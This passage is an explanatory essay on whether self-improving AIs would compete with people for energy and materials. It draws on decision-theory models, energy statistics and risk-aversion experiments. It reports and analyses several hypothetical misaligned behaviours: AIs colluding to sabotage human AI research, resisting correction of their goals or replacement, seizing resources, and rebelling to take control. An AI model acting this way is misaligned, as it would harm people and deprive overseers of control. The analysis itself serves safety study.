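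AIs that would each rather not improve themselves might do so anyway if they expected others to. Companies and countries are in that position now. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better, because they could show one another their code, predict one another if they were copies, and be few at first. They might even prevent people from building stronger AI by corrupting researchers' data, planting bugs or damaging equipment. They would have another motive to do this, because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

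The plan to share code has a weakness, which Salib acknowledges in a footnote. AIs would have to work out one another's intentions from the code, and that may be as hard as the problem that stops AI1 from aligning AI2. If they could read code well enough to trust one another, they might also be able to build successors they trusted, and would then have less reason to avoid improving themselves. Sabotage would bring AIs into conflict with people even if neither side was short of energy.

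### Gans's jungle economy

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models a "jungle economy", in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI whose goal is to make paper clips starts with no strength, but it can use resources to become stronger. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it takes to gain, the AI continues until it can take everything from everyone.

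Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that becoming stronger requires a specialist whose goal is power. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paper-clip AI and would take all its resources. The paper-clip AI can expect some paper clips without the specialist and none with it, so it never switches the specialist on.

Research specialists are safe for the paper-clip AI, because they cannot take anything and it can withhold resources from them. So the AI in this model improves itself. It might learn, for example, to make paper clips from a wider range of materials, and so have a use for more of the world's resources. But it can get those resources only by trade, so Gans infers that people cannot end up worse off. The model is therefore less relevant to premise 2 than to premise 6, the claim that an AI would be able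 to prevail over people.

Salib considers both of the model's main assumptions debatable, and Gans acknowledges what happens without them. If a single AI can become stronger and still hold itself to its original goal, it has no dangerous specialist to fear, and taking everything is again its best plan. Gans writes that the paper cannot establish whether an AI could do this.

### Can an agent keep its goals?

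Everitt and colleagues had proved a year earlier that an idealised agent can. In their model, an agent can replace its utility function or its whole way of choosing actions at any step. What it does with this ability depends on how its designers have told it to value the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. Its best move is to adopt a function that gives the highest possible score to everything.
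- An *ignorant* agent judges by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now. It sees no difference between changing itself and not doing so, and may wreck itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent also judges by its present utility function, but foresees how a changed version of itself would act. It makes only changes that do no harm by its present standards.

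Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess AI that enters its moves as text. Because of a bug, the program also accepts a command that changes the AI's utility function so that it always returns the maximum. A hedonistic agent enters the command, but a realistic agent does not, because it foresees that it would then have no reason to play well and would win fewer games.

Salib's argument works best for a realistic agent, which cares what its successor will want and can foresee it. An ignorant agent could unknowingly create a successor that Salib's AI1 would fear. A hedonistic agent doesn't care about keeping its present goals, but it won't necessarily become more and more capable, since it can be perfectly satisfied without achieving anything. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its score. Everitt and colleagues associate this kind of agent with reinforcement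 learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. They also warn that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its goals.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change will do and always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak relaxed both assumptions in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020). If an agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or goals, the ability to modify itself does not increase the worst possible loss, but if its choices are slightly imperfect, that loss can grow exponentially.

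The growth comes from discounting. Suppose an agent can get at most 1 unit of utility per step, values each step 10% less than the one before, and may overlook losses worth up to 0.01 today. A loss of 0.1 that is 22 steps away is worth slightly less than 0.01 today, so the agent may accept a change that leads to it. By the formula in Tětek and colleagues' paper, after about 67 steps the loss can equal everything the agent could still have achieved. This is a worst case, not a forecast, and people in the model have no chance to intervene. But it shows how an AI could approve every upgrade as nearly harmless and still end up with a successor the original would have rejected.

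A further difficulty is that the successor is supposed to reason better than its maker. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant compare the trust this requires to planning a trip to a new city. Travellers plan a route but not each step, and trust their later selves to work out the rest.

An AI that insists on proof cannot easily extend this kind of trust. Suppose AI1 will approve AI2 only if it can prove that everything AI2 proves is true. If AI2 reasons by the same rules as AI1, or by stronger ones, AI1 would have to prove that its own rules prove only true statements. The logician Martin Löb showed that if such a system can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. A system that could prove its own reliability for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The simplest solution is for AI1 to approve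 only successors with weaker rules, but that would make them worse at reasoning instead of improving them.

Logicians have found ways round parts of the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the contradiction. But Demski and Garrabrant note in *Embedded Agency* that results on trusting a future self cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one. They also describe the opposite failure, in which an agent trusts its future self without good reason and puts off a task for ever because it can always do it later.

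None of this would stop an AI from improving itself if it accepted test results in place of proof, as AI companies do. It does support one of Salib's points, that being a machine gives AI1 no obvious shortcut to trusting a better machine.

### When an AI would take the risk

Upgrading may be worth the risk even if a successor could be dangerous. Suppose that in the 100-period example each upgrade has a 10% chance of producing a successor that makes nothing the original agent wants. The agent's best plan is still to make eight upgrades, with an expected output of about 2,204 units. The chance that all eight go well is only 43%, but an agent that maximises expected output would accept that. It would refuse to upgrade only if the risk per upgrade were above about 44%.

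The agent might do better to solve alignment first. If that took 20 periods and removed the risk, the agent could make 1,280 units in the remaining 80. With a 10% risk, upgrading straight away is worth more, at 2,204 units, so the agent would not wait. With a 20% risk, upgrading straight away is worth only about 859 units, so the agent waits, as Salib predicts. A longer future also favours waiting, because it allows more upgrades, each of which could end in disaster. The agents with the strongest reason to improve themselves may therefore also be those with the most reason to solve alignment first.

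An AI might not need a general solution to alignment to improve itself, because many improvements don't change its goals. Everitt and colleagues mention changes that make an agent compute faster but behave in essentially the same way. An AI can check such a change by running the old and new versions on the same problems, much as Anthropic does when it asks Claude to speed up training code. And if AI1 wants there to be many paper clips, regardless of who makes them, it has no objection to being replaced by a better paper-clip maker. Salib accepts that an AI might gladly let a successor replace it if they shared exactly the same priorities, but expects most AIs to care about their own output, because training usually rewards them for it.

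Rivals can also make not upgrading the greater risk. Suppose that an upgrade has a 50% chance of going wrong and is therefore worth 90 expected units, compared with 100 for not upgrading. If the agent has more than a 10% chance of losing everything to a rival unless it upgrades, upgrading becomes the better choice. *Prediction* relies heavily on this fear of rivals, and argues that an AI could never completely rule out a rival somewhere in the universe. Salib hopes that AIs would agree to hold back from upgrading, but each would need good evidence that the others were keeping to the agreement.

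An AI may also have no choice. Companies already have their models help build the next ones, and a model can do that work without any view on whether its successor should exist. Salib excludes AI systems that lack a basic model of their own goals from the argument, but calls the possibility that people could use such systems to improve AI "a serious danger". If a more self-aware model refused to help, its developer could retrain it or use another, unless the model could resist. Salib's objection is therefore strongest where people no longer decide what AIs do, which is the situation Omohundro's argument was about.

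## Would an AI ever be good enough to stop?

A limited goal may not stop an AI from improving itself. An AI that improves itself only to reach some other goal has no reason to continue once it has reached that goal, but it may keep checking whether it has. Bostrom imagined an AI with a goal of only 32 paperclips that never stopped checking that it had them. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a similar AI the goal of making exactly one million. A small factory could make them, but the AI would keep building sensors and computers in case it had miscounted or its memories of making them were false.

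Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading guide to his book, defines it as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure for its goal, in a way that harms people. Another example is Minsky's Riemann hypothesis machine, which seeks more computers before it succeeds as well as afterwards, because the amount of computing the proof will take is unknown.

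The real proof also needed checking. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and announced it on 20 November 2026. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), it is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that they had run it through several proof-checking programs and found every step valid. They could have kept checking, since all the programs might conceivably share a fault, but unlike Bostrom's AI, they had other uses for their time and computers.

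### The price of another check

Suppose that success is worth 2 units of utility and the agent starts with an even chance of having failed. Each check, including repairing any fault it finds, halves the chance of failure. The first check cuts that chance from 1/2 to 1/4, which adds half a unit of expected utility. The second adds a quarter, and check number *n* adds 1/2ⁿ. The checks together can never add more than 1 unit, but each adds something, so an agent that loses no utility by checking never stops.

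Now suppose that each check uses resources worth a millionth of a unit. Check 19 adds 1/524,288, which is nearly two millionths. Check 20 would add 1/1,048,576, slightly less than the value of the resources it uses, so the agent stops after 19. If each check used a thousandth as much, the agent would stop after 29. The process ends soon even when checks use very little, as long as every check uses the same amount.

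Later checks may use more electricity, though, because finding rarer faults takes better instruments. Suppose that each check uses twice as much electricity as the last, and that the agent counts a small penalty for every unit it uses. Each time that penalty falls to a quarter, the agent makes one more check and uses about twice as much electricity in total. If the penalty becomes a million times smaller, the agent uses about a thousand times as much electricity.

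The danger therefore arises when an agent's utility function includes no penalty, or far too small a penalty, for using a resource. This penalty can be very different from the market price. If an AI can take a town's electricity without paying, and doesn't care about the people who live there, the effort of taking it is the only deterrent.

Bostrom expects that effort to shrink as technology improves. Once an AI can build self-replicating spacecraft, a single launch could eventually bring in the resources of many galaxies, so it would be worth making even if the extra resources were almost useless. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use them to calculate better plans for it and build stronger defences around it. Discounting the future would not necessarily stop the expansion, because the AI would discount the effort of a future launch as much as the value of the resources gained.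 But Bostrom accepts that an agent without such technology may find that more resources aren't worth the effort of acquiring them. Self-improvement can therefore weaken an agent's reason to stop, by making resources easier to get.

### Satisficers

The economist Herbert Simon observed that people rarely look for the best option and instead choose one that is good enough. A satisficer is an agent built to do the same, accepting any outcome above a set standard.

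*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer whose standard is an expected nine paperclips. It meets the standard once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, and then has no reason to make more or recount them. But it could also meet the standard by extreme means, such as turning the Earth into paperclips.

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to modify itself may well become a maximiser. A maximiser does at least as well as a satisficer when both are judged by the same utility function, so becoming one can be an easy way to meet the standard without working out a complicated plan. The satisficer could also build a separate maximiser, which might keep going after the satisficer's standard was met. As some readers objected, a satisficer that already meets its standard has no reason to change, but one that has just received a hard task doesn't meet its standard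 yet.

One reader described a case in which Sally, whose standard is an expected nine paperclips, can meet it only by becoming a maximiser. She is about to toss a coin on a game show. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected prize is 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten, so its expected prize is nine. Sally therefore turns herself into a maximiser before the toss. She could instead choose a complete plan in advance and stick to it, but she would then behave like a maximiser anyway.

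### Bounded utility

A satisficer of this kind would also accept absurd gambles. If a plan has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, the expected number is ten, which is above the standard. Designers can prevent this by capping the utility function so that more than nine paperclips are worth the same as nine. The agent would then much prefer making nine to taking the gamble.

An agent with a capped utility function is still a maximiser, however. If the cap is nine paperclips, the agent has no reason to make more, but it still maximises the chance that it has nine. With no penalty for using resources, it will count them for ever, so it needs such a penalty as well as a cap.

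Designers might instead tell a satisficer never to let its expected utility fall below the standard again. But a reply to Armstrong's post points out that the AI could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it met the standard, because its estimate could never fall without new information.

### Time limits

If the goal is to have a million paperclips by midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can affect whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep checking. If the goal is instead to make them "as soon as possible", the agent will make them quickly but may then keep checking forever that it did.

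A goal that repeats can also give an AI a reason to stop checking its work. Suppose the AI has to make a million paperclips every year. If it seized power stations to recount this year's batch, people might fight back and stop it making next year's. After thousands of recounts, being stopped is much more likely than finding another mistake in the count. This risk protects people only while they are strong enough to threaten the AI.

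A time limit doesn't make resources more expensive before the deadline, and a powerful AI could do a lot of damage in an afternoon. Machines it built to help might also keep running after the deadline, because it would have no reason to switch them off. A short deadline removes most of the incentive to self-improve, as the worked example with 15 periods showed, but many of the jobs people want AI to do take years.

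### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to reduce the agent's score for every change it makes to the world beyond its task. One reader of *Superintelligence 12* suggested asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world", arguing that any AI able to understand "make 10 paperclips" could understand the rest too.

An AI could probably understand an instruction to limit its effects on the world, but understanding an instruction doesn't make an agent care about it. The designers would have to put a penalty for changing the world into the AI's utility function, and decide what to compare the world with. If they compare it with how things would have been had the AI done nothing, an AI that saves a patient's life receives a penalty for everything the patient does afterwards. It could reduce the penalty by making sure the patient did very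 little. If they compare the world with how it was when the AI started, the AI has a reason to prevent people from changing anything. The size of the penalty is also hard to choose, because an AI will ignore a penalty that is too small and may do nothing if the penalty is too large.

Another reader proposed limiting the energy used by everything under the AI's control. This is simpler, and it directly limits one of the things that people and AI might compete for. But an AI could get around the limit by persuading people or other AIs outside its control to do the work with their own electricity.

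### Choosing at random

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that deliberately doesn't choose the best action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an AI tasked with making money on the stock market. A maximiser would pursue the largest possible winnings even if that caused a crash.

Taylor's alternative, a quantiliser, starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a human trader might take. It ranks them by expected profit and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth. This makes any action at most ten times as likely as it is among human traders. If one in a million of their actions would cause a crash, the quantiliser's chance of causing one is at most 1 in 100,000. A maximiser would cause a crash every time if that was the most profitable option.

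The guarantee gets weaker if the agent makes many choices separately. Each choice can make a step ten times as likely, so a harmful plan with six steps can become up to a million times as likely. Designers could avoid this by having the agent choose a complete plan at the start, but that could make the agent less flexible.

A quantiliser also gives up most of the benefits of superhuman ability. *When to use quantilization* notes that the method requires a task where doing slightly better than a human is enough. It adds that an AI's actions could have astronomically good or bad effects, so even a small chance of the worst ones may be too high. AI companies want systems that do much better than people, so competition would push them to choose from a smaller and smaller top fraction of actions, which would bring a quantiliser closer to a maximiser.

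### AIs that need little

If a small share of the world's resources could almost fully satisfy an AI's goal, the AI would have less to gain from taking the rest. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, recommend training AIs to value each extra dollar, or the equivalent in compute, less than the one before. In their main example, an AI with *w* dollars has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01*w*). Its utility rises toward 1 but never reaches it, so the AI always prefers more money to less. But once the AI has $1,000, another dollar is worth only about 1/22,000 as much to it as the first.

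This makes it cheap to pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning control of the universe and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. An AI that values every dollar equally would refuse to cooperate for less than half the universe. For the risk-averse AI, the whole universe is worth about 1, so the rebellion is worth about 0.5. If it thinks people are 51% likely to keep a promise to pay it $394, that promise is worth just over 0.5, so it cooperates. Spread over time, the payment is about ten cents a day.

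An even more risk-averse AI might prefer stealing a near-certain $10 to working for a less certain $394. Thornley and MacAskill also concede that the method fails if the AI is nearly sure to win, because people can't make their payment more certain than that. They hope to pay earlier, weaker AIs to help with safety research. Risk aversion also doesn't give an AI a stopping point, because the AI would still take more resources if it could get them without risk and without giving anything up.

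Companies can safely train this attitude only with small sums, so the attitude has to carry over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it prizes far larger than the world economy. Before training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time. The best methods raised this to about 70%, but the model still often chose the option that stood for rebellion.

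Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing the attitude as part of the model's character. They gave one copy of a model a written description of a risk-averse agent, and trained another copy to respond the same way without it. When they changed the format of the questions, the best versions of two Qwen models chose correctly in 90% and 95% of the tests of excessive risk-taking. Models trained directly on the original questions chose correctly in between 46% and 57%. With two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model learned to turn down gambles that it should have accepted.

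### Do language models behave like maximisers?

The checking argument assumes an agent that compares the expected utility of continuing with that of stopping. Language models usually stop for other reasons. A model ends its answer by producing a marker that it learned in training to put there, and the people running it also limit its time and money. One reader of *Superintelligence 12* remarked that nobody would pay the electricity bill of a maximiser that never finished. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested stopped with much of their budget unspent.

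Agents built from language models can stop too early or get stuck repeating themselves. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of AI agents on long projects in computational biology, found that stopping too early and repeating the same failed step were the two faults most strongly associated with low scores. Of the 65 attempts in the top-scoring group, one stopped too early and none got stuck repeating itself. So an agent that does this work well usually also stops at the right time. An agent stuck in a loop wastes electricity because it is failing, not because it is trying to be more certain.

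There is also evidence that models given a limited goal can start maximising instead. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simple tasks modelled on biology and economics. Some required keeping a quantity near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. In a post about the experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that in various scenarios the models began to ignore the target and tried to increase the quantity without limit. They argue that ordinary forgetfulness doesn't explain this, because the errors systematically resembled those of a runaway maximiser. If so, a model can understand a limited goal and still not stick to it.

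Newer models also treat gambles more as a maximiser would. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or none. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.1 as worth about 9.3, while GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral, choosing whichever option had the higher expected number of tokens. Many recent models did much the same whether the prize was money, computer chips or something else. This is the opposite of what Thornley and MacAskill recommend, but it doesn't seem inevitable as models become more capable. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and its choices depended more on context, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

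These were mostly hypothetical bets at even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the answers may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. A model that calculates expected values when someone offers it a bet won't necessarily seek more tokens. "Maximiser" therefore poorly describes how most language models end a task, though it fits some of their choices about quantities. Finishing a task also doesn't end the push to improve, because the company can immediately give the model another one, such as building its successor.

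## How much energy and material would continued improvement need?

Building and running a successor model uses chips and electricity at every stage, from the first small experiments to running copies of the finished model. AI has greatly reduced the human effort, but not the need for computing power. Anthropic writes that running an experiment now takes people almost no time, "even if it still has costs in compute".

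The chips come from factories that need very pure silicon and water, and helium to cool their equipment. A data centre needs memory, copper cable, land and a cooling system, which may evaporate a lot of water. Supplying it with electricity takes power stations, transformers and transmission lines. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that a leading AI data centre can cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including its computers. That is five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power plant.

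A computer turns electricity into heat that is hard to reuse, but its copper is still there when somebody scraps it. A data centre therefore competes with people for energy only while it runs, but for metal and land as long as it stands.

### Electricity use today

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's total. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. In April 2026 the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, with those built mainly for AI accounting for about two thirds of the increase. By November it expected about 1,000 TWh, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

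Self-improvement uses only part of this electricity. Data centres also handle email, video and banking, and those built mainly for AI used roughly 150 TWh in 2025. Running finished models now takes more energy than training new ones, and some of that energy goes to AI research, such as Claude's work on Anthropic's code. Improvement therefore uses more electricity than training alone but less than AI as a whole.

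For the world as a whole, these amounts are manageable. Under the IEA's projection, data centres will use about 100 TWh more each year than the year before. Renewable output should grow by about 1,000 TWh a year over the same period, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. But the IEA still expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for large American data centres in 2030, and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China.

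Demand is also concentrated in a few places. By January 2026, developers had asked to connect more than 230 gigawatts (GW) of large projects, mostly data centres, to the Texas grid, where demand has never exceeded 85 GW. They will not build all of these projects. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) lists 93 large AI sites worldwide with a total projected capacity of around 50 GW, nearly as much power as all the world's data centres together drew on average in 2025.

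### Shortages

Companies cannot get this equipment as fast as they want it. AI chips need a particularly fast kind of memory. A leading system had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Making a gigabyte of this memory takes as much factory capacity as making three gigabytes of the ordinary kind, so when the factories are full, each gigabyte made for AI can displace three meant for phones and laptops. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to start production, and the IEA thinks the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

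Packaging, the step that encloses a chip and provides it with power and cooling, was another constraint in 2025. Electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines take around five, and a grid connection can take five to ten in many places. Factories, hospitals and new housing also need transformers and connections. The war in the Middle East has damaged facilities in Qatar, which used to produce about a third of the world's helium. Chip factories have no good substitute for helium, and hospitals need it for MRI scanners.

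AI already competes with people for materials, but through ordinary purchasing. Companies run by people place the orders, and other buyers pay more or wait longer. The same pressure affects household bills and contributes to local opposition to data centres.

Richard Socher, who runs Recursive, a startup trying to automate AI research, thinks supply chains are a reason not to fear self-improving AI. Even a robot factory that made more robots "would need supplies", he said at a conference on 7 December, and an AI that improves itself still needs compute (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*).

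Socher has a commercial interest in reassuring people, but the shortages support his point about speed. Analysts estimate that memory manufacturers can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. A smarter AI could design chips that need less memory, but new factories would still take time to build.

The objection, though, assumes premise 4, that improvement consumes energy and matter. It is more useful against premise 6, which requires the AI to prevail. People who run mines, factories and power stations could refuse to supply an AI they thought dangerous. At present they sell to anyone who can pay, and AI companies can pay a great deal. If machines controlled by AI eventually did the mining, manufacturing and building, people could no longer cut off the AI's supplies by refusing to sell.

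### Better software and the rebound effect

An AI can also improve without more hardware. Researchers estimate that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. A company can get these savings by installing better software on the machines it already has. The best AI chips have also done 30% to 40% more work per watt each year, although this improvement is slowing and a company has to buy and install the new chips to benefit from it.

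Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce total energy use. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noted that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because steam power became worth using for more jobs. This increase in demand is called the rebound effect. If the energy needed for each task halves, total energy use falls when people do fewer than twice as many tasks, and rises when they do more. The second case is known as the Jevons paradox.

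AI seems to be a case where total energy use rises even as efficiency improves. The IEA says that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet data centres built mainly for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If they had done the same kinds of task in both years, and each task had taken a tenth of the energy in 2025, they would have done 15 times as many tasks that year as in 2024.

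The tasks have also changed. The IEA estimates that a medium-sized model's chips use about 0.05 watt-hours to generate a short text, while an agent that reasons through several steps uses about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much. An agent can also keep working when nobody is waiting for an answer. Many people would have started using AI even if efficiency had improved more slowly, so not all of the growth in AI use is a rebound.

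Whether a self-improving AI would show the same pattern depends on whether it has a stopping point. An AI with a fixed job, such as making a million paperclips, needs half as much electricity if it becomes twice as efficient. But if an AI always has a use for more research, efficiency makes extra electricity more valuable. If a kilowatt-hour used to power one experiment and now powers two, it may be worth using even if it was not quite worth using before. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on premise 3, that the push to improve will not stop at a harmless level.

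### Can software improve fast enough on its own?

If AI could improve its own software faster and faster on a fixed number of chips, it could become much more capable before it needed more resources. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. The main objection is that testing ideas takes compute, so a million brilliant AI researchers sharing today's chips would spend much of their time waiting to run tests.

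How serious the wait would be depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments. Economists often use a formula for this kind of question:

progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here compute and labour each equal 1 today, and progress is the speed of research relative to today. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace compute. As ρ approaches zero, progress becomes the square root of compute times labour, so with compute unchanged, a million times as much labour makes research 1,000 times as fast. Cotra used the same assumption to calculate that tripling the pace of research would take nine times the labour.

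If ρ is −0.2, a million times the labour makes research only about 24 times as fast. Even unlimited labour could make it at most 32 times as fast, because the compute term stays at one half, and one half to the power −5 is 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay from the research group Forethought, gives a ceiling of about 30 for this value of ρ. The ceiling depends heavily on ρ. It is 4 if ρ is −0.5 and 1,024 if ρ is −0.1.

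A speed-up capped at thirtyfold would still allow very rapid progress. If software efficiency doubles every eight months now, a thirtyfold speed-up would shorten the doubling time to about eight days, at least until discoveries became harder to make.

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the formula to the same data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version implied that labour could replace compute easily enough that there was no ceiling, while the other implied that research needed both and that there was a ceiling.

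Another approach is to estimate how many times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double. If the number is more than one, and AI supplies the research, each doubling makes the next arrive sooner. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in November 2025, gives a rough estimate, based on figures on AI labs, of close to one when both compute and labour grow. But if compute contributes two thirds of the growth in inputs and then stops growing, the number falls to about a third, and progress slows. Epoch AI proposes experiments to settle the matter, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring their progress.

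Some evidence suggests that software and hardware improve best together. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many of the algorithms that have improved language models help more when the model has more compute. Researchers with a fixed number of chips might never discover how valuable such an algorithm is. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this argument for a bottleneck suggestive, but says that the data is shaky and that automated researchers might find ways around the bottleneck.

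Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software improvements alone could produce more than three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates. It says the result depends heavily on guesswork.

If software can keep improving without more compute, an AI could improve a long way on existing chips and would not need to compete with people for energy at first. It might then be far more capable by the time it needed more. If compute is a bottleneck, improvement will be slower and people will have more time to respond, but the AI, or the company running it, will need more chips and electricity from the beginning. The people most sceptical of a software explosion therefore have the strongest reason to accept premise 4.

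### What repeated doubling would mean

Using 485 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year takes an average of about 55 GW. The table shows what this figure would reach if it kept doubling, and how long that would take if each doubling took five years or one.

| Doublings | Average power | Roughly equal to | At 5 years each | At 1 year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 GW | All data centres in 2025 | Now | Now |
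| 6 | 3.5 terawatts (TW) | The world's electricity output today | 30 years | 6 years |
| 15 | 1,800 TW | The extra heat that Earth would retain if carbon dioxide doubled | 75 years | 15 years |
| 21 | 120,000 TW | All the sunlight that Earth absorbs | 105 years | 21 years |

The second row follows from the IEA's figures. If 485 TWh is slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity, the total is about 31,000 TWh a year, or an average of 3.5 TW. For the last row, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, and Earth intercepts it over an area of about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, which gives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

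A doubling time of five years is close to what the IEA projects. Data centres built mainly for AI grew much faster in 2025, and at 50% a year they would double about every 1.7 years. If all data centres grew at that rate, the six doublings would take about 10 years and the 21 doublings about 36.

The IEA expects investment of $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, roughly the period of the first doubling. If capacity kept doubling, the sixth doubling would add 32 times as much as the first. At the same cost per unit, that would require about $125 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Growth would almost certainly slow long before then unless AI made building much cheaper or the economy much larger.

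Even so, the calculation shows why exponential growth can exhaust a limited supply with little warning. After five doublings, data centres would use half as much electricity as the world generates today, and one more doubling would bring them to the full amount. Whether people went without would depend on how much the electricity supply had grown by then, which the table does not show.

### Physical limits

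In theory, computers could do far more with the energy they already use. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which is proportional to temperature. At room temperature, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. A very good AI chip of 2025 does about 2 trillion operations a second for each watt, at the 16-bit precision often used in training, so each operation uses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 170 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. This comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because an operation involves many bits. But even if an operation erased 1,000 bits, it would still use about 170,000 times the minimum.

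Closing a 170,000-fold efficiency gap would allow about 17 doublings of computing with no extra electricity. If chip efficiency improved by 35% a year, that would take about 40 years, so physical limits wouldn't require a growing AI to use more energy any time soon. An AI might still do so because building more machines is quicker than waiting for better ones, or to have both more machines and better ones.

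Landauer's minimum applies to erasing information, not to all computing. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation reversibly, keeping enough information to run each step backwards. It could then copy the answer and undo its working instead of erasing it. Such a computer could use less energy than Landauer's minimum would otherwise allow, but only if it ran slowly, and it would need more memory. Correcting errors would still require some erasure. Reversible computing could therefore reduce the energy an AI used but increase the material it needed.

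The minimum energy needed to erase a bit also falls with temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, about the temperature of deep space, it is a hundredth of what it is at room temperature. Refrigerating a computer on Earth would use at least as much energy as it saved, so the advantage exists only in places that are already cold.

Heat is a more immediate limit than Landauer's minimum. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses, including electricity from clean sources, ends up as heat in its surroundings. After 15 doublings, data centres would release about 3.6 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. That is close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, about 3.9 watts per square metre, which would eventually warm the planet by around 3 °C.

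How much an AI's energy use would warm Earth depends partly on the source. Energy from nuclear reactors, or beamed down from satellites, would all end up as extra heat on Earth. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed Earth anyway, though dark panels on pale desert absorb more than the sand would. But an AI that relied on these panels would need a lot of land, and in the extreme case the panels would leave no sunlight for crops.

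If data centres instead ran on nuclear energy, 21 doublings of their energy use would mean that Earth had to radiate about twice as much heat as it does now. The heat that an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by about 19%. With no other changes in the atmosphere, the average surface temperature would go from 15 °C to nearly 70 °C. Many chips already run hotter than that, but people could not survive it. An AI could therefore make the climate unliveable for people by using energy that nobody else wanted, without taking any electricity or metal from them.

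### Resources beyond Earth

Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. This suggests that an AI needing enormous amounts of energy could collect it in space instead of competing with people for supplies on Earth. Computing in orbit would also keep most of the waste heat away from Earth.

Companies have begun testing and planning data centres in orbit. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite to test one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and Google announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres.

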